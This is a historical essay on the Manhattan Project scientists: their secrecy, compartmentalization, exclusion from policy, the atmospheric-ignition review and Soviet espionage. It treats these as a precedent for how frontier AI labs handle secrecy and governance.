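# The Manhattan Project's scientists as a precedent for frontier AI labs

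## How the bomb project gathered the physicists

The Manhattan Project was the US-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it from 1942, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project drew many of the world's leading physicists into secret laboratories. The best-known laboratory was Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the design and assembly of the bombs. Some of the scientists later tried to limit how the government used the weapon, a few passed its design to the Soviet Union, and many campaigned after the war over who should control atomic energy.

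That record now interests people who work on artificial intelligence because the wartime project has parallels with frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like the project, these companies rely on scarce specialists, keep much of their work unpublished, and build something with effects well beyond the organisation itself. The history bears on whether such an elite can keep its secrets, influence how others use what it has made, and shape the rules that come afterwards. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recommends the bomb as a case study for new technologies but not as an exact guide. He compares it to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", since AI is not a weapon, the world is not on the brink of total war, and companies may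 do much of the work.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of this process, called fission, within weeks. Each split releases energy and new neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows exponentially in a chain reaction. If the number doubles at every step, about eighty steps are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. In a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface, so a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

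Natural uranium will not explode, however large the lump. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A reactor overcomes this with a moderator such as graphite, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting uranium-235. But slow neutrons are no use in a weapon. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb, explained in a 1987 essay for The New York Review of Books that the heat would blow the uranium apart before the reaction got very far.

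One solution was to extract nearly pure uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so enormous plants had to separate them by a mass difference of just over one percent. After that, the bomb was fairly simple. It used a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium into another.

The other way to make a bomb used a reactor. There, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns, in two steps, into plutonium, which can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium, which is far cheaper than sorting isotopes. But a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that sets off the reaction before a gun can bring the pieces together. Explosives have to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, a technique called implosion. The United States pursued both routes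 at the same time and dropped one bomb of each kind, three days apart.

### From Einstein's letter to Army control

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. He saw its military use and told few people. When news of fission reached America in January 1939, he and a handful of other immigrants were the ones who went to the government. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote in the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they "hardly realized what needed to be done". He named Szilárd, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, Victor Weisskopf and Enrico Fermi as the group behind the early efforts.

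Their first approaches achieved little. In March 1939 Fermi met representatives of the Navy, who expressed interest and asked for further news. That summer Szilárd turned to Albert Einstein and drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August, on the possibility of extremely powerful uranium bombs. Einstein signed the letter and, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, also helped to write and revise it and to decide how it should reach the President. Einstein later said he would never have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist close to Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt responded with a Uranium Committee and $6,000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

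The famous letter did not start a serious bomb programme. By November 1940 the physicists had spent only about half of the $6,000, on graphite and cadmium. A year later, according to Smyth's figures, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

One reason for the delay was that nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back, which was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. Frisch and Peierls, two refugees in Britain, reached a far lower figure. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass in the autumn of 1939 without putting numbers into it. Around February 1940, according to the American Nuclear Society's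 *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, and they calculated that a pound or two might be enough for a bomb. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that such a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Their estimate of the quantity was much too low, but the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was still light enough for an aircraft to carry.

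The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible and estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times that. A correct estimate might have persuaded fewer people.

Accounts differ on how the British findings persuaded Washington to act. According to the Nuclear Museum, which draws on the historian Richard Rhodes, Lyman Briggs, chairman of the Uranium Committee, locked the report in his safe without showing it to the committee's members. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, discovered this on a visit and roused Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, who helped carry the message to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's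 wartime research. In Smyth's less dramatic account, Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, had already seen British drafts informally that summer, and several American physicists were urging the same course. Oliphant's visit was probably one of several influences, though Peierls too thought that Lawrence's agitation, added to the others, changed the pace.

When Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, the President told him to move as fast as possible on research and development but to come back before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Two months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. The following March, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) proposed handing the whole matter to the War Department once the production plants were ready to start. *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942) raised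 no objection, provided that Bush was certain of the department's arrangements for "absolute secrecy". In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves of its Corps of Engineers in charge, and the project received the top priority rating for materials. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before his appointment and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

### A small part of a very large project

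At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand people in the United States. Because turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product. The project cost $1.83 billion through August 1945. That was a large sum for a single weapon, but it equaled only about nine days of American war spending and little more than a third of what the armed forces spent on clothing.

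Nobody took a census of the scientists, so Ord relies on an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 across the country, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. If that is right, scientists were between 1 and 2 percent of everyone who ever worked on the project, and perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 of them worked at Los Alamos. The project's money was distributed in much the same way.

| Where the money went | Share of cost |
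|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium separation) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Research and development | 4% |
| Air Force (bombers and training) | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

On these numbers, the project looks like a construction programme with some physics research attached. The historian Peder Anker (2025) argues for roughly that view in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*. He points out that engineers and chemists outnumbered physicists, and argues that if anyone deserves the credit for the bomb, it is Groves. This is a fair correction to the popular story, but headcounts are a poor guide to which people a project could have done without. Ord distinguishes work that needs "grind", which money and ordinary labour can supply, from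 work that needs "insight", where a few very able people can produce sudden progress. Separating uranium was mostly grind, but implosion needed a great deal of insight, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, and Teller.

### Why the scientists were scarce

Scientists were cheap to hire but hard to find, because radar and other war work needed the same people, and no country could produce many more elite physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bombs. More money could speed up a factory in that time, but it could do little to increase the number of people able to design an implosion bomb.

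The United States began with a large network of well-funded universities. Nazi persecution added to its supply of physicists by driving Jewish scientists out of Germany and then out of much of Europe, and these refugees helped staff the programmes competing with Germany's. The persecution also damaged German physics and weakened the country's own uranium programme. Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes a campaign against theoretical work as "Jewish physics" in which the SS investigated even Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate who was not Jewish and who became the central figure in the German uranium effort.

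The refugee physicists had the most reason to fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Szilárd certainly feared it. But Peierls, himself a refugee, thought there was a more plausible explanation for why refugees worked on the bomb in Britain: British physicists already had urgent war work, and the refugees were the main group still available. These motives matter for how the scientists behaved later. People who joined out of fear of a German bomb might be expected to reconsider once that fear had gone, while those who joined because a post was open had no such reason to. The project included both kinds of people, and no doubt many with mixed motives.

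### Who held authority

People who are hard to replace can often bargain over the terms of their work, and the physicists had influence on technical questions. In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the Uranium Committee under Bush, who barred foreign-born scientists from membership on security grounds, according to the Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush*. Szilárd, Fermi, Wigner and Teller had attended the committee's earlier meetings, but none had a seat on the new one. The exclusion did not last, because the committee needed their help. Gregory Breit, one of the new members, kept consulting Wigner and Teller, and by the summer of 1941 Fermi was chairing a subcommittee on theory that included Szilárd.

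When Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, he explained that scientists in Britain also advised on how to use the weapon, which American scientists did not yet do. Roosevelt chose to keep American scientists out of policy and confined discussion of general policy to six people: himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Officials came to call them the Top Policy Group. Bush told the physicists that their job was to build the weapon and that they could not even discuss policy. Ord takes this from Rhodes and adds that one of Bush's aims, according to his diaries, was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the chain-reaction work.

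The small group is well documented. Smyth lists its members, and in his letter of March 1942 Bush reserves policy and international relations for them and leaves "the technical aspects" to physicists, chemists and engineers. The evidence for the order to the scientists is Rhodes's account, which fits the letter closely. The order excluded the people doing the work but not everyone with scientific training, since Bush was an engineer and Conant a chemist.

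Ord calls this a large mistake. He argues that much of the best thinking about atomic weapons at the time came from the scientists, partly because the politicians spent so little time on the subject. The government could have commissioned the scientists' written advice without having to follow it. A President at war wants as few people as possible discussing a secret weapon, but this objection would be stronger if those few had made use of their exclusive say. At that same October meeting, Roosevelt and Bush talked "at some length" about controlling the bomb after the war, but the Department of Energy records no follow-up.

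Army control added a Military Policy Committee in September 1942. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and senior officers also sat on it. The committee was responsible for developing and manufacturing the bombs and for "the plans for their use as a weapon". Groves directed the work. The laboratory directors served under him, including Oppenheimer at Los Alamos and Compton at the Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, where Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in a reactor in December 1942.

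On 15 December, within two weeks of Fermi's success, the committee estimated in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, less than a quarter of the eventual bill. It also noted that any reactor built for power would produce a probable explosive as a by-product, which raised questions of postwar international relations "of the greatest gravity". It asked the President to give instructions on these at the appropriate time. The Chicago physicists, whose reactor had made the question urgent, were not supposed to discuss it under the rule of 1941.

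## Secrecy among the scientists, 1939 to 1945

Some physicists began keeping nuclear research secret more than a year before the government's order of 1941, over the objections of others, including Fermi. In remarks published in 1955, Fermi said that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists, and that Szilárd was mostly responsible. Mark and Scher (2025) quote him in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of AI regulation, and treat the episode as the forerunner of state secrecy over research.

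### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

Szilárd first proposed a pact in 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He had also patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists were unimpressed, according to the historian Spencer Weart (1976) in *Scientists with a secret*. They suspected him of wanting money and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

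In January 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Szilárd, by now in New York, asked Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a chain reaction that would probably never happen, while he thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

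On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was one of the few that could do the same experiments. He warned that fission might release neutrons and that bombs might follow, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his fission research but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

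The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilárd and Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted that the majority should decide, and he asked the journal to delay publication. Once he saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia.

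While Pegram deliberated, Szilárd's friends came close to an international agreement. On 31 March Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts but agreed to the plan. A team in Washington working on similar experiments also agreed.

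The French refused, replying that the plan came too late because an American news service had reported the Washington team's neutrons in February. Szilárd cabled back that this work was harmless, since he knew those were a few stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. The French still chose to publish. Weart gives several other reasons, drawn from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the team needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since the discoveries were their own. Bohr had no such stake, but he also doubted that the discoveries would stay secret.

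On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government. In Germany, physicists wrote independently to the education ministry and the war office, and a secret meeting on fission followed on 29 April.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success", but success would probably have gained months rather than years. After hearing the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, and German physicists had read the same news.

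### Graphite and plutonium in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American journals kept publishing on it much as before. Szilárd asked the Uranium Committee to act, and even proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications that would have established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilárd had already begun doing so in February, when he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper arguing that a reactor could probably be made to work.

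The best-known result that the physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, can serve as a reactor's moderator only if it absorbs very few. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson put carbon's absorption cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor look feasible. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram then asked him to keep the number secret, and he did.

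For decades, the censorship of Fermi's graphite measurement looked as though it might have changed the war. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption than Fermi had. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart and Quist, the latter in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, both suggest that Fermi's number could have changed the direction of the German program.

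Newer research makes this hard to believe. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) went back to the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements.

| Source of the figure for pure carbon | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
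| Met Lab, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Fermi's figure was close to the modern one largely by accident. Impurities in the commercial graphite he used should have raised the reading, but faults in the method probably cancelled out their effect. Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had predicted the same figure in 1939, so the Germans would have learned from publication what he already expected.

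The Germans lacked pure graphite. Their best product contained nearly five times as much boron, a strong neutron absorber, as the graphite the Americans eventually used. The German graphite's corrected absorption cross-section was 7.7 millibarns, barely below the 7.8 that a German theorist had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. A German Army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material, was also in very short supply, and the steel industry needed it.

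The Americans had also struggled with boron. They solved the problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania company was using, and with a top-priority order that took over the largest graphite manufacturer's production. Fermi's number might have strengthened Hanle's case, but it would not have given the Germans access to coke that pure.

Soviet physicists correctly worked out how well graphite slows neutrons and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, where the Germans could have read it. According to Ord, the Germans appear not to have noticed. The British had also measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out, and they learned of the mistake only when the Americans told them. On this evidence, the secrecy may have misled the British as much as it hindered the Germans.

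The other important case was plutonium. In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilárd a paper predicting that a reactor could make plutonium, then undiscovered, and that the new element would undergo fission. Turner saw this as a way to get energy from uranium-238, but Szilárd recognised the advantage of an element that chemists could separate. Szilárd replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official policy was coming, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

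Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem.

Turner's silence probably did little to slow Germany, where physicists had the same idea by July 1940. British physicists had it in early 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it through espionage in 1943, and only then found the neptunium paper, which had been in print for three years. Turner's paper might have alerted them sooner, since it spelled out the connection to fission that McMillan and Abelson had missed. But Soviet physicists had overlooked the neptunium paper and could have overlooked Turner's too.

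### The physicists' review system

The neptunium paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit organise the censorship he was already arguing for. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed each paper around by mail, released the harmless ones and gave the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Delayed papers would keep their original dates when they were published. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. But by June 1940 France was falling, and the editors agreed to the plan.

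Within a few weeks the system covered American fission research, without government participation. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, which discovered plutonium that winter, submitted its findings to the *Physical Review* but withheld the details from publication until after the war, according to an *Inference* review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

Because of the censorship, prominent names disappeared from American journals. Soviet physicists noticed and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord doubts there was any realistic way to avoid this.

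Katja Grace studied Szilárd's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and *New report* (MIRI, 2015) summarises her findings. The secret patent neither kept the chain reaction secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone. They may not have made much difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The research on graphite makes a large effect less likely still. But Szilárd could not have known in 1940 how badly the German programme would do, and keeping a few papers out of print was a precaution with little downside.

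### Compartmentalization

Breit's system still allowed selected researchers to see one another's results. The government's system was stricter, and scientific administrators introduced it before the Army was involved. When Bush and his colleagues set up the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, they adopted compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their own job requires. Quist explains that they needed to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought the rule had been too rigid but had probably made the services more willing to share information.

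Groves inherited the rule and enforced it more strictly. His staff broke up plant blueprints, divided orders for raw materials among many suppliers and had some equipment made and assembled in different places, so that few people could work out what it was all for.

The obvious argument for compartmentalization is that a spy or a careless talker can give away only what they know. Groves told the Senate in 1946 that he had been following Roosevelt's written instructions. In 1954 he gave a different reason, saying that if he had shown Compton, Lawrence and Oppenheimer the whole project, "they would never do their own job", because too much of it was scientifically interesting. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later said that secrecy had been essential to avoid outside interference with the command, a less noble reason but quite believable given the project's deadline.

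Secrecy largely failed to hide the project's existence from other physicists. Oppenheimer told the Senate that by late 1944 probably every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was doing. Even the government's *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 mentioned a uranium programme with priority over every other mineral. Secrecy protected the project's details much better, at least from the public.

Szilárd presented the scientists' case against compartmentalization to the Senate in December 1945. He argued that it works for military operations, but that research depends on people putting separate facts together. His main example was the uranium-235 bomb. He said the Americans should have seen in the autumn of 1940 that it was feasible, but had to learn this in 1941 from the British, who were not compartmentalized. Without that delay, he argued, the United States would most likely have had bombs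 before the invasion of Europe.

The first part of this is plausible. Ord confirms that the American programme overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years until the British explained it, and Quist thinks Breit's secretiveness about fast-neutron research contributed to the delay. Breit resigned from that work in May 1942, partly because he found security at the Met Lab too lax, and Oppenheimer replaced him. The claim about the invasion is much weaker, because it assumes that a government that had barely funded the work would have acted at once.

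The Navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate the isotopes. Groves knew about it in December 1942, but his project did not adopt the method until 1944. By Szilárd's account, at least two scientists broke secrecy rules to get the information to Oppenheimer, whose laboratory then officially requested the information it already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

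Groves wanted the same divisions inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not be done that way and won considerable openness within the laboratory, according to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, a review of Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer. Feynman, then just out of graduate school, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Robert Serber stood at a blackboard and explained everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb. Hans Bethe, a far more senior physicist, tried out ideas on Feynman, who told him when he thought they were crazy. This openness did not extend beyond the laboratory. Censors read the mail, and the Army tried to keep what Los Alamos knew from reaching other sites. The openness also gave no protection against someone already inside, such as Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

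### The hazard at Oak Ridge

The danger of keeping sites apart became clear at the Oak Ridge uranium plants. The staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, and the physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see why. The Army objected at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

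The senior staff knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most workers knew neither. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, so by Feynman's estimate a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction if it was dissolved in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the uranium would not have exploded like a bomb.

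Oppenheimer told Segrè to record where uranium would collect throughout the Oak Ridge plant, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noted a large lot of boxes in one room but had missed another lot on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

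The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had instructed him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought it over for a few minutes and agreed.

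Feynman was a great storyteller, but the chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the staff had learned of the problem only because a visitor from Los Alamos broke compartmentalization. Not everyone agrees that the plant was in danger, however. J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment for it. He said that Los Alamos only suggested a larger safety margin, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. Googin may well be right about the equipment, but his account does not address Feynman's point about boxes stored on either side of a wall. Even in Googin's account, the people handling the uranium needed outside advice that the Army's policy had been keeping from them.

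### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At Oak Ridge, the physicists could at least check one site's work from another, but they had only themselves to judge whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, a group led by Oppenheimer and Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a container of heavy hydrogen. Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If that reaction sustained itself, a single test could burn the whole atmosphere.

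Not everyone in the group took the idea of a runaway reaction seriously, but Oppenheimer reported it to Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk. The physicists immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller's first assumptions were so cautious.

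Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the first explosions. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air grew hotter, to a low of about 1.6. But they had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and a further kind of energy loss widened the margin. The low point also lay at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

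Ord gives the physicists credit for taking the danger seriously, but he objects to how they settled the question. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the people checking the calculation were the ones who wanted the bomb. He also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else that their checking was good enough.

To show how such experts can go wrong, he cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb released three times as much because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the Castle Bravo scientists left a reaction out, while the 1946 report deliberately overestimated how much reaction would occur. The report's answer was right, and its method was better protected against that type of mistake. Still,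 nobody outside the project could check whether its assumptions were cautious enough, or even knew that there was a question.

### The Smyth Report

By 1945 Groves knew that the war would end, that his scientists would go back to their universities, and that he could not stop them all from talking. He therefore commissioned the official account now known as the Smyth Report to define what they could discuss. Its contents were public, but anyone who revealed the important secrets it left out could face prosecution. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

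*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* covers isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but omits implosion and some other technical details. It even describes the Columbia group's graphite experiments of 1940 and early 1941. Szilárd and Fermi had quarrelled over whether to publish research in this field.

By the time the Smyth Report was published, Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret to every government, which was that an enormous investment could produce a weapon. No government could be sure of this before the bombing. Ord thinks the report would still have greatly helped many countries' programmes. The Soviet Union gained less because its spies had already supplied much of the content, and it used the report mainly to confirm what they had sent.

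The one exception was a sentence in the first version on reactor poisoning, in which a fission product builds up, absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Poisoning was one of the details Groves had meant to keep secret, and the second version omitted the sentence. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

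## What Soviet spies learned and how much it helped them

The Soviet readers who compared the two versions of the Smyth Report already had thousands of pages of secret British and American papers, most of them supplied by a handful of people. The best evidence on those people is *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, a set of extracts that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied from the agency's files between 1993 and 1996. Outside historians cannot check his notes against the originals, but some of the main identifications also appear in Venona, the Soviet cables from the 1940s that American codebreakers later deciphered.

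Two Soviet services, state security (later called the KGB) and military intelligence (the GRU), sought information about the bomb. They recruited separately, and in August 1943 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence complained that both were pursuing the same few scientists.

### Spies in Britain and Canada

John Cairncross was a civil servant with no part in the research, but as private secretary to a British minister he could read secret war papers, including the MAUD committee's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Ord, following Rhodes, says Cairncross sent his summary to Moscow in September 1941, while a KGB review from August 1945 dates his first atomic papers to the end of 1941. On either date, the Soviet Union had the British conclusions within months of American physicists receiving them. The KGB review called his papers the starting point for organising atomic work in the Soviet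 Union. Ord presumes that the Soviets recruited him at Cambridge University, where one student estimated that about 150 people belonged to communist cells.

Ord's list of important spies leaves out Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist and longtime communist who worked on reactors in a Cambridge laboratory. The laboratory received regular reports on American progress under an exchange agreement. On his own initiative, Broda wrote an account of what he knew, and the KGB's London officers sent it to Moscow on 10 January 1943. Two weeks later he met a Soviet officer in an underground station and agreed to supply more information. By August the KGB regarded him as its main source on atomic work in Britain and the United States.

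In March 1944 Broda handed over an American reactor design. That summer a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library where the laboratory kept its secret reports. The KGB had the key copied, and Broda brought out all the American reports in the latest batch. He was so offended by any hint of payment that his handlers were afraid to give him a present.

In November 1944 KGB planners noted that most of their information about the American project was coming from London, not from their officers in the United States. Groves had much less control over a library in Cambridge, England, than over his own laboratories, which he could compartmentalize as he liked.

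Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the Canadian branch of the project from 1943 to 1945. He passed the Soviets documents and samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Their contact with him probably began before he went to Canada, because the KGB complaint of August 1943 already lists him, in London, as one of the people both services were pursuing. Ord, however, writes that they recruited him in Canada. After his arrest in 1946, May said he had acted for the safety of mankind.

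### Spies inside the American project

Klaus Fuchs was a refugee physicist and a member of the outlawed German Communist Party. He joined the British bomb project in May 1941, and the GRU recruited him that August through another German communist. He first sent it calculations for a uranium bomb. In late 1943 he moved to New York to work with Peierls on gaseous diffusion, a method for separating uranium isotopes, and in August 1944 he went to Los Alamos.

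By then the KGB had taken Fuchs over. Harry Gold, an American courier, first met him in New York in February 1944. They met much less often once Fuchs was at Los Alamos, which staff could leave for only one day a month. Gold saw him in February, June and September 1945. In June Fuchs told him that the first test would take place around 10 July (it took place on 16 July) and gave him papers that appear to have included the design of the test bomb. Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed account of the implosion bomb to October, which is probably when the September papers reached Moscow. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

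Fuchs had accepted occasional gifts of money from the GRU, but in February 1945 he turned down $1,000 from the KGB and said he was working without pay. His political beliefs also ended his spying. He told KGB officers in 1960 that the British had suspected him but had no proof, and that he confessed because he had come to doubt Soviet policy in Eastern Europe.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate working as a physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered information to the Soviets while on leave in New York in October 1944. His friend Saville Sax had suggested giving them a report. Hall first went to the office of a Soviet film distributor, where the director sent him to a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper. The journalist, who worked with the KGB, asked Hall why he would reveal his country's secrets. Hall answered that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could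 blackmail it at the peace conference.

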